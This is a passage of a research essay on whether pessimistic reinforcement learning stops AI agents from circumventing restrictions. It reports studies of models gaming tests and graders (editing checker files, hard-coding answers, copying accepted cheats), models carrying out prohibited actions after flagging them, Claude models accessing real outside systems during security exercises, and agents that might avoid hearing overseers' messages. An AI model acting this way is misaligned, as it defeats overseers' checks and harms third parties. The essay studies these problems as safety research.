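Designers block the ways around a restriction that they know about and try to keep examples of them out of the training data. The ways left open are mostly ones nobody thought of, so vetted data should contain few examples of them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers towards probing the test system. This fits the argument, but Kouremetis counted only cheating, so the shift doesn't show that probing was less familiar to the models than looking up answers.

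EleutherAI, a research group, measured how often exploits occur near the start of training. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits in coding problems and tested it on other kinds of exploit. After one training step, the model carried out a successful exploit in two of about 10,000 attempts, even though every problem included a hint explaining how to do so.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, which the models could change. Six of the eight models they trained by reinforcement learning alone never learned to cheat by changing that file.

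Reward-hacked responses can also be statistical outliers compared with the responses a model gave before reinforcement learning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports this pattern in a reward model's internal representations of the responses. This is close to a direct test of whether an uncertainty score would flag reward hacking, but it concerns answers that a reward model scores highly, not actions that break a rule.

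*U-Space* (2026) found an internal difference between hacked and honest responses to the same tasks in three language models. Translated into the models' own vocabulary, the difference corresponded to words such as "bizarre", "fake" and "grotesque". It also identified kinds of cheating that the researchers had not used to find it, but they needed 70 labeled pairs to find it. The detector in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) also learned from labeled examples, and it caught every labeled hack with few false alarms. A network may therefore contain enough information to recognize a hack even when its uncertainty estimate is not high.

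### Exploits in text and in vetted data

A model may know about an exploit it has never used. In 2025, Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on two sets of artificial documents about reward hacking, one in favor of it and one against. Most of the change in how often the models hacked came within the first 64 training steps.

Vetting training data can also let examples of hacking through. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the check, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these had passed by hacking, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on that same check.

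After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several that had previously resisted the hack began using it. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking in 96% of its answers, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. A low starting rate was therefore a poor predictor of how readily a model would learn the exploit.

How familiar those examples look would depend on the pessimistic method. If all 187 or so count as trials of one action, the penalty in the first worked example is only 0.037. A bypass with an estimate of 0.80 then scores 0.763, well above the permitted fix at 0.65. The penalty in conservative Q-learning depends instead on the bypass's share of the records. With α = 0.05 and a policy that uses the bypass half the time, it would be about 2.03.

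### How training makes an exploit familiar

An agent that learns by trial produces its own data, and reward determines which behavior becomes more common in that data. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured this with a harmless exploit. A small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. The experimenters repeated this with words that the model used more or less often at the start.

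| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. This directly measures novelty and shows that rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

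With real coding exploits, the starting rate is a less reliable guide to later hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked 325 training runs and noted when hacks made up at least half of the responses. A higher starting rate did not necessarily make this happen sooner, but sampling more responses per problem could, probably because rare hacks turned up earlier. In one of their two settings, solutions that were simply wrong but passed the visible examples were fairly common at first, while solutions with hard-coded answers were much rarer but eventually took over.

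An average run in that collection contained about 59,000 responses. At the rate EleutherAI observed after one training step, an exploit would occur by accident about twelve times in such a run, often enough to make the pessimistic agent in the first worked example switch to the bypass. Pessimism could slow this by making the first few successes less attractive, but the number of exploits would still rise unless the agent also avoided exploring.

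An agent may also become sure that an exploit will be rewarded before using it often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked how well models had learned what a flawed grader would accept. On average, this measure crossed its threshold about 40 training steps before frequent hacking began.

An agent can become more familiar with a workaround without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row and kept a memory of the earlier games. They often needed several games to find a hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

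A flaw that earns reward can look ordinary, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one model to write counseling replies and another to write stories, each with a reward model as its only source of reward. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Scores from the reward models kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks fell.

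Baldo and colleagues measured how common the flaws became, not how uncertain either model was. Still, a reply that begins with "Okay" is not unusual, so a penalty on unusual replies would probably have missed the problem, which was the repetition. In their remedy, another language model reads 32 responses every five training steps and writes a penalty for any suspicious pattern it finds. On the counseling benchmark, the final score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them.

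### New plans made of familiar steps

Suppose the programming agent can get around the restriction in three steps. Each step appears a thousand times in its records, but the combination never does. A penalty of 0.5/√n on each step totals 0.047, so a bypass worth 0.80 scores 0.753 and beats the permitted fix. The penalty would be large only if the agent's description of its state included the earlier steps, because taking the last step after the other two would then count as new.

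Penalizing unusual sequences as a whole would penalize harmless ones too. If an agent has two equally likely options at each of twenty steps, every possible sequence has a probability of about one in a million. In theory, Cohen and Hutter's worst-case agent could avoid this problem if a short program could recognize the dangerous combination.

EleutherAI found that early exploits often came from unremarkable reasoning. It searched the models' written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had no such word in the reasoning, and the early exploits looked accidental. Later in training, when exploits were common, only 16.7% of 192 had no such word.

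This may help explain why a simple measure of familiarity failed. EleutherAI tracked the probability the model assigned to example exploits, but the early trend in that probability predicted which types of exploit would become common no better than chance. A method that first generated reasoning natural to the model predicted them almost perfectly, though there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits.

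### Being confidently wrong about the surroundings

An agent can also mistake a new situation for a familiar one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

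The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic paused the record at one point and asked how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%.

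That revision could matter to a worst-case agent. Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent has only two world-models, one in which the target is simulated and one in which it is real. If the agent gives the real-target model a 5% probability, it has to include both models. At 2%, it can ignore the real-target model. A pessimistic agent's caution is limited by its starting beliefs, which here were biased towards carrying on with the task. Disagreement between the copies in the ensemble might have raised an alarm, but only if they had judged the evidence separately, since copies that shared the same context could have made the same mistake.

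Misjudgment was only part of the problem, however. Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was live did stop the model from using its original route.

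Anthropic measured whether agents misjudged their surroundings and acted harmfully, not whether their actions were novel. The reruns still show a limit of pessimism about reward. If an action achieves the assigned task whether the target is real or simulated, uncertainty about which it is does not lower the action's worst-case reward. That uncertainty would matter only if the reward also counted harm to outsiders.

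### Unfamiliar is not the same as unapproved

The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule, so an agent can cheat using familiar actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the institute's tests GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. The model already had the information it needed about the rule.

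The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, likewise measures only misbehavior. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate could mean that the exploit was unfamiliar to the model, that the model failed to find it, or that the model recognized it as forbidden, and each explanation has different implications for pessimism.

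The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) come closest to separating familiarity from approval. Vaid gave agents coding problems with one faulty test, which a correct solution could not pass, and told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated.

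Seeing the cheat made it more familiar, and the label showed that it paid. Vaid also varied these separately:

| What the agents saw | Cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A working cheat, with no source or label | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat to copy | 30 of 68 | 4 of 68 |

Learning what the system accepts apparently had the larger effect, although the two rows come from different experiments. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents who saw an accepted cheat also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance, even though the cheat was equally familiar in both cases. Most agents still copied it, which suggests that knowing the method also mattered.

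Vaid did not measure how probable or uncertain the cheat seemed to the agents, so these results are also about misbehavior. But they suggest why pessimism about measured reward might have little effect here. The statement about acceptance removed most of the doubt about whether cheating would be rewarded, while the rule against it stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so an agent can be familiar with a rewarded exploit and still not use it.

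Unlike an uncertainty penalty, a penalty for breaking a known rule need not shrink with experience. In the first worked example, the bypass scores 0.775 after 400 successful trials and the permitted fix scores 0.65. If the designers also subtract 0.20 from any action they have forbidden, the bypass scores 0.575, and its score can never exceed 0.60 however often it succeeds. The penalty works only if something reliably recognizes the bypass as forbidden.

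## What conservatism costs

The most obvious drawback of pessimism is that it penalizes useful discoveries as much as circumvention, because both are unfamiliar. In the first worked example, a harmless new debugging technique scored 0.30, the same as the bypass, so the agent refused both. Some pessimistic methods also undervalue actions the agent has taken many times, which leads it to choose badly among familiar options. And if the agent asks a mentor whenever it is unsure, the mentor has to spend time answering.

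### A break-even rule

Suppose a harmless new action gains g, a harmful one loses L, and a share q of the new actions the agent would take are harmful. Taking them all yields (1 − q)g − qL per action on average, and refusing them all yields zero. Refusing therefore pays when

q > g/(g + L)

With g = 0.02 and L = 1, the break-even share is about 2%. If a harmful action loses 1,000 instead of 1, the share falls to about one in 50,000. Both g and L have to measure what the designers want rather than proxy reward, which counts a successful bypass as a gain.

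Harmful actions may make up a much larger share of the new actions an agent would take than of all new actions. Suppose 1,000 new actions are available and ten of them, or 1%, are harmful. If those ten are bypasses that earn full proxy reward, a greedy agent will rank them near the top. If it takes only the 50 highest-ranked actions, 20% of them will be harmful.

The agent can also ask a mentor. If the mentor always judges correctly and each request reduces the payoff by h, asking yields (1 − q)g − h. This is better than refusing when h is less than (1 − q)g, and better than acting without asking when h is less than qL. At q = 2%, asking is the best option if h is below 0.0196, which is almost the entire gain from a harmless action. The threshold falls to 0.001 at q = 0.1% and 0.002 at q = 90%. Asking is most valuable when acting and refusing have nearly equal expected value, and least valuable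 when the mentor would nearly always give the same answer.

### Too cautious to reach the goal

Gaskett (2003) provided an early warning about extreme caution by testing a worst-case algorithm called Q̂-learning. According to García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the algorithm compares its old estimate with the new target after each trial and keeps the lower one, so an estimate can fall but never rise.

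Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 trials it will almost certainly fail at least once, and Q̂-learning will value it at zero from then on. The agent would then prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.10 to this action. With the 0.5/√n penalty from the first worked example, the same action would score about 0.97.

Gaskett ran Q̂-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and random outcomes. The agent never reached its goal, and García and Fernández report that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. Gaskett also tried a compromise with the target

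r + γ[(1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)]

where κ sets how much weight the worst next action gets. With κ = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, though it sometimes reached the goal.

The compromise sharply lowers value estimates because κ, the weight on the worst action, compounds with each choice. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives 0, there is no discounting, and the agent has ten choices left along the cliff's edge. At κ = 0.5, the route's estimated value is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, even if the agent has walked it safely a thousand times. At κ = 0.1, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

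Neither algorithm becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, so both are closer to risk aversion than to pessimism. Gaskett's results are a reason to avoid caution that experience can't reduce, but they don't measure the harm done by a penalty that shrinks with data.

### When good examples are rare

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) can limit an agent's performance when most of its training data shows bad behavior. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed recordings of random and expert behavior from two simulated robots, one walking and one running. Each mixture had a million samples, and the random share ranged from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance declined as the random share grew.

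One possible reason for the decline is that CQL penalizes expert actions more when they are rarer in the data. In the tabular formula, with α = 0.05 and a policy that always takes the expert action, that action's estimated value falls by 0.05 if it makes up half of the records and by 0.45 if it makes up a tenth. But the number of expert samples also fell from 500,000 to 100,000 across the mixtures, so conservatism may not account for all of the decline.

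Zhang and colleagues group similar records into clusters and train more often on the small ones. They also tighten the lower bound on value, which brings the estimates closer to the true values. Their method matched or beat the leading alternatives on most tasks. However, a small cluster may contain bypasses instead of expert behavior. In the earlier table, a bypass in 1% of the records had a value of −1.65. Training on those records often enough to make them 10% of the samples would raise that value to 0.60.

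In more recent benchmarks, the effect of pessimism on performance varies by method and task. In the 2025 comparison by Ni and colleagues, the agent without deliberate pessimism easily beat CQL on the movement tasks but trailed other pessimistic methods, slightly on those tasks and by a wide margin in the mazes. CQL's low score therefore seems to reflect a weakness of CQL more than a general drawback of pessimism. The 2026 warehouse comparison is consistent with this, since only CQL gave up much immediate reward.

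These scores combine the reward an agent loses by refusing good unrecorded actions with the reward it loses by undervaluing recorded ones. They don't measure how many bypasses the caution prevented.

### How much help a safe agent needs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid catastrophe while still learning. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it across all steps. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

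The agent can reuse advice because of an assumption called local generalization. If it copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the extra risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

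In rough outline, the construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 0.0025%. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong half the time, so it makes about 450,000 risky choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

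The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by keeping weights on candidate policies and updating them with the help it requests at random times. It also asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, which limits the risk of each mistake.

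If describing an input takes n numbers, regret over T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, lowers the exponent for requests to (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table shows what these rates imply for a million steps if every other factor in the bounds equals 1.

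| Numbers describing an input | Steps with a request, 2024 bound | Steps with a request, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

At the follow-up's rate, requests for help fall to 1% of steps after 100 million steps when one number describes the input, and after 10⁴⁴ steps when ten numbers do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" when n, the count of these numbers, is large, because the agent needs enough advice to cover the whole input space. It suggests that a set of initial records could greatly reduce the need for help.

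These are upper limits, and actual requests may be far fewer. The pessimistic imitator, for example, made far fewer requests in its toy task than its bound allowed.

The follow-up also covers reward. It compares an agent and a mentor who start from the same state and then act independently, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the first step gets no credit for doing its best afterwards. The average reward the agent loses per step shrinks at the same rate as the share of steps on which it asks for help. This result requires the agent to measure distances between states perfectly, which is much like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has such a detector. An imperfect one can waste the mentor's time with too many alarms or raise too few and let the agent act when it should have asked.

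An agent without a mentor can abstain instead, as in Plaut's later work. Abstaining takes up nobody's time, but the agent gives up whatever the unfamiliar action would have earned. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that lack one.

### Whether a safe agent would always defer

Shah worries that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter reply informally that an agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal and should far outperform people. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, they argue, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than its mentor.

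This reply is most convincing for moderate pessimism, but the safety theorem may require a β extremely close to 1. Even then, an agent may be able to learn ordinary patterns from a manageable number of observations. Suppose it starts with even odds on a pattern and each observation doubles the odds in the pattern's favor. It needs seven observations to be more than 99% sure, and 18 to pass the 99.99951% that gave a 1% bound on failure in the earlier example. If 1 − β has to be 4 × 10⁻³³, it needs 108 observations.

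The agent can't rule out ruin after an event that has never happened, because a model can fit everything observed so far and still predict ruin after that event. The agent could study a harmless new kind of experiment for years and still defer to the mentor on whether to run it. It might become much better than people at combining actions that have precedents, but it would depend on the mentor to set new ones. Ebtekar and Cohen list a fuller study of such tradeoffs in their own agent as future work.

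Designers can respond by adjusting how cautious the agent is. Heger, who proposed Q̂-learning, also described a version that ignores outcomes below a chosen probability. With a cutoff of 2%, the action that fails once in a hundred trials is valued at 1 again instead of 0. But the agent would also ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the right cutoff depends on how much is at stake.

It may be better to confine strong caution to actions that could do serious harm. Suppose half of 1,000 new actions have effects that people can easily undo, and 5% of the actions in each half are harmful. A harmless action gains 0.02, a harmful reversible one loses 0.02, and a harmful irreversible one loses 1. Taking all the actions loses 6.5 in total, refusing them all gains nothing, and taking only the reversible ones gains 9.

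This policy is sensitive to sorting mistakes. Mistaking nine of the 25 harmful irreversible actions for reversible ones would eliminate the gain. An agent that searches for high proxy reward may be especially likely to find the actions its designers have misjudged.

One way to confine caution is to restrict which policies an agent may follow and leave its value estimates unchanged. García and Fernández point out that when a method distorts these estimates, they no longer reflect the true long-term value of the agent's actions. A separate constraint avoids this problem, but designers still have to choose a threshold that is neither too strict nor too permissive.

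*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a constraint based on rights against harmful interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property. An AI system would discard any plan it predicted might violate these rights. An adjudication body would settle a small minority of cases directly, and its rulings would serve as training examples. The system could still pursue unusual plans that violated no one's rights. The proposal is a framework rather than a technical solution, and the system would have to recognize violations in situations unlike its training examples.

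### New ideas and new effects

An agent can produce novel work without taking an untested action in the world. A mathematical proof may use a method nobody has seen before, but a person or a program can check it before anything depends on it, so a wrong proof wastes only the time spent checking it. If that loss is 0.001 and a correct proof gains 0.02 after checking, the agent breaks even when slightly over 95% of its proofs are wrong, so it should keep proposing them even if 19 out of 20 are wrong.

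A penalty on unusual text would be a poor fit for work such as writing proofs. The χ² method, for example, would discourage a rare correct proof as strongly as a rare wrong one, although a checker could tell them apart. Designers could instead let the agent write freely and apply the penalty only when it acts on the result.

Many actions take effect before anyone can check the results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential message is similar. A simulation can test such an action in advance, but the test is only as reliable as the simulation is accurate.

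The programming agent could try its new debugging technique on a disposable copy of the code, and after a dozen successful trials the technique would outscore the permitted fix. But the bypass would also succeed on the copy and would score just as well after a dozen trials. Trials on a copy therefore help only if somebody judges them by what the designers want rather than by the proxy reward.

Checks on ideas have limits. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. An idea can also have effects before anyone checks it, for example when someone reads an agent's argument for wider access and is persuaded. And an agent that is allowed to be less cautious in rehearsals has to know when it is rehearsing, but the Claude models in Anthropic's security exercises did not know.

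## Whether pessimism survives learning, further training and the agent's own choice

Even if designers accept the drawbacks of pessimism, their agent may not stay pessimistic. New evidence reduces the agent's uncertainty, and further training can overwrite its low value estimates. An agent that can predict its own later decisions may also have reason to change how it makes them.

### What learning settles

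In Cohen and Hutter's worst-case agent, the predictions of the world-models in the top set eventually match the true environment under the policy the agent is following. The gap between that policy's pessimistic value and its true value therefore shrinks to zero. Setting β very close to 1 delays this but does not prevent it.

Designers want the agent to become sure that permitted work, such as fixing bugs, earns reward, because it would be of little use otherwise. But as long as nobody tries the bypass, a thousand more fixes may leave the agent just as uncertain about it, because models that predict different rewards for the bypass can predict the same reward for every fix.

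Once the records include the bypass, the same process raises its estimated value. The agent judges world-models by how well they predict the rewards it receives, so the surviving models all come to predict a high reward for the bypass. The agent is right to drop its penalty if the reward measures what the designers want, since an action that looked risky has turned out well. But if the reward is a proxy, the agent has only become sure that a known exploit works. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same record of high rewards.

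An agent with only a few models may become this certain without any trials if ordinary builds train every model to predict that reward depends on the contents of the results file. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent remains somewhat uncertain as long as the twin stays in the top set.

How long doubt lasts also depends on how the agent updates its set of distributions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes two extremes. Under full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution and discards none, so it learns nothing about which of them are right. Under maximum likelihood updating, it keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most probable. Kovach's own rule discards distributions whose likelihood falls below a threshold and updates the rest.

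For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and a bet pays 1 on heads. With full Bayesian updating, a maxmin agent still values the bet at 0.2 after 8,000 heads in 10,000 flips. With maximum likelihood updating, it values the bet at 0.8 after a single head. If it keeps every distribution that is at least 1% as likely as the best one, its valuation rises to 0.8 once heads lead tails by four, because each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four. Full updating would therefore keep the agent cautious but make it nearly useless, while maximum likelihood updating could end its caution after one lucky success.

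### How fine-tuning revises conservative values

Developers often train an agent on recorded data and then fine-tune it online, where it learns by trying actions. A policy trained by conservative Q-learning (CQL) can get worse when fine-tuning begins. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to value estimates far below what any sensible policy would earn.

Suppose an agent finishes offline training with an estimated value of 0.20 for the permitted fix, which actually earns 0.70. Early in fine-tuning, the agent tries a sloppy fix and earns 0.30. The sloppy fix now looks better than the permitted one, so the policy shifts toward it. The policy recovers only after new trials correct the estimate for the permitted fix.

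Nakamoto and colleagues call this "unlearning". They observed it in a simulated task where a robot had to pick up and place an object while ignoring a distractor. CQL's policy started fine-tuning with about half of the best possible return, then got worse. It recovered while its Q-values rose to their true range. Three other offline methods, TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC, started at about the same level but improved slowly.

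Their remedy, Cal-QL, changes one line of the program. It replaces CQL's push-down term with

α E[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))]

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy in state s, usually the behavior in the records. If an action's value falls below V_ref, lowering it further no longer reduces this term, so the push stops. If the recorded behavior earns 0.50 on average, the proper fix keeps a value of roughly 0.50 or more, and the sloppy fix at 0.30 doesn't tempt the agent. Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on nine of 11 fine-tuning tasks, in some cases by 30–40%.

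Nakamoto and colleagues did not study circumvention, but V_ref also limits how far training pushes down the value of an untried bypass. CQL might have driven that value far below zero, whereas Cal-QL stops pushing it down at about 0.50, much closer to the 0.70 that a permitted fix is worth. If the agent does try a bypass that earns 0.80, there is no error for either method to correct, because the bypass does earn more proxy reward than the fix.

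Continuing with CQL during fine-tuning would delay the switch but not rule it out. In the earlier example, the bypass overtook the fix once it made up about a fifth of the records. If new experience supplies half of the training samples, the bypass reaches that share when it makes up 40% of the new experience. Low values learned offline therefore protect the designers mainly by making the first few trials less likely.

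### Pessimism's Paradox

An experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that a cautious start makes later reward hacking worse. The researchers first trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model. A coefficient τ keeps the language model close to a reference model. They trained one version at each of three values of τ, then trained each version online to score highly on three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

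To measure damage, they divided the average reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

| τ in offline training | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high τ narrows the range of answers the model gives, that the reward models disagree more about the answers in this narrower range, and that online training exploits the disagreement.

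Their measurements give little support to the first step. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. During online training it rose slightly for the most conservative model and fell slightly for the least conservative one, the reverse of the predicted collapse. The paper's theory doesn't support the step either. Its proposition states that entropy never rises with τ, while the proof concludes that it never falls. Neither is true in general, because a very large τ reproduces the reference model, which may have higher or lower entropy than a model trained with a smaller τ.

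The statistics are also weak. The paper claims significance at the 5% level, but it covers only three settings of τ. Even if τ had no effect, the damage figures would fall in this order one time in six. The curve fitted to them has three adjustable parameters, so it can pass through all three points whether or not it has the right shape. The recommended limit of 1.082 for τ depends on that curve.

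The damage measure also has problems. The difference was negative for most of the run, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the reward-model score relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative sign as overestimation by the reward models, but overestimation would make the difference positive. At the lowest τ, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. The cumulative figure excludes all these negative values.

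The experiment also did not isolate the effect of offline training, because the penalty for departing from the starting model during online training grew with τ too. Even if it had, the result would be only indirect evidence about pessimistic value estimates, because a high τ keeps a model near its reference without lowering the value of uncertain answers. The experiment does not show whether conservative pre-training helps or harms later on, but it is a good reason to measure reward hacking both before and after fine-tuning.

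### A plan that the agent will not carry out

Maxmin agents can also come to disagree with their own plans. In Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose an agent wins a prize worth 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Worst-case chance of winning, before the draw | Worst-case chance of winning, after hearing "not yellow" |
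|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black, because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls. After hearing "not yellow", it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. Red's chance is now at worst 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, while black's is at worst zero, if all 60 are yellow, so the agent switches to red. Betting on black was attractive only as a hedge against uncertainty about yellow, and the agent no longer needs that hedge.

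An agent that foresees the switch values its future behavior at 1/3 and its original plan at 2/3. It would therefore give up almost 1/3 to bind itself to black, or to choose black now and never hear the news. This could be a problem for oversight, since the news an agent would rather not hear might be a message from its overseers.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such consequences discredit the idea that Ellsberg's choices are rational. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), considers several kinds of agent. An agent that doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on black, then bet on red, which leaves it worse off, whatever the ball's color, than if it had chosen red without the fee. If the agent foresees the switch, it may refuse free information.

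An agent that always sticks to its plan avoids both problems but lets money already spent affect its choices. Suppose the prize for yellow costs 0.30 in advance. Buying it and later betting on black is worth 0.667 − 0.30 = 0.367, and betting on red without it is worth 0.333, so the agent buys the prize. At a price of 0.40, it doesn't buy the prize and plans to bet on red. Once the agent learns "not yellow", the two cases differ only in what it has already spent, yet it bets on black in the first and on red in the second.

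Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds because in ordinary life someone may be manipulating them, and that people wrongly carry this habit into experiments. Their explanation supports pessimism in machine learning more than they intended. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, much as if someone had manipulated the estimates. But the agent can correct for this with ordinary probabilities, so it is a reason for caution more than for maxmin in particular.

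### Soares's objection to the maxmin rule

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that the maxmin rule does not make an agent cautious. In one example, you must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average $3) | Gain $2 |
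| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average $5) | Gain $10 |

A maxmin agent that cares only about average winnings is pessimistic about which box it faces, but it averages over the known odds inside the box as usual. It assumes it has the worse box, where drawer A averages $3 and the safe drawer $2, so it opens drawer A, which loses $1,000 in 99% of cases. An agent that gives the boxes even odds values drawer A at $4 and the safe drawer at $6, so it takes the safe drawer.

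Soares also objects that maxmin agents must "play defensively forever", however favourable their experience. This is true of full Bayesian updating in the coin example, but not of rules that drop unlikely distributions, such as Cohen and Hutter's. Another of Soares's examples is a bet on a tennis match that has already finished. If the agent's set includes one distribution that gives probability 1 to Anabel having won and another that gives probability 1 to her having lost, the agent will refuse to bet at billion-to-one odds, even if it can choose which player to back.

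Soares would put caution into the utilities instead. A person who dreads losing $1,000 should give that loss a very low utility and then maximize expected utility. This works if the utilities include everything that matters, but a proxy reward may leave out the harm that makes a bypass bad. Soares concedes that people can't put accurate utilities on their options and may therefore find maxmin a useful rule of thumb, and an agent trained on a proxy reward is in much the same position.

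### What the defenders give up

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009), a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that these oddities come from having to choose among three attractive properties. A theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, be dynamically consistent (agents carry out their plans), or be consequentialist (agents consider only what can still happen). It can have any two of these properties in full, but not all three.

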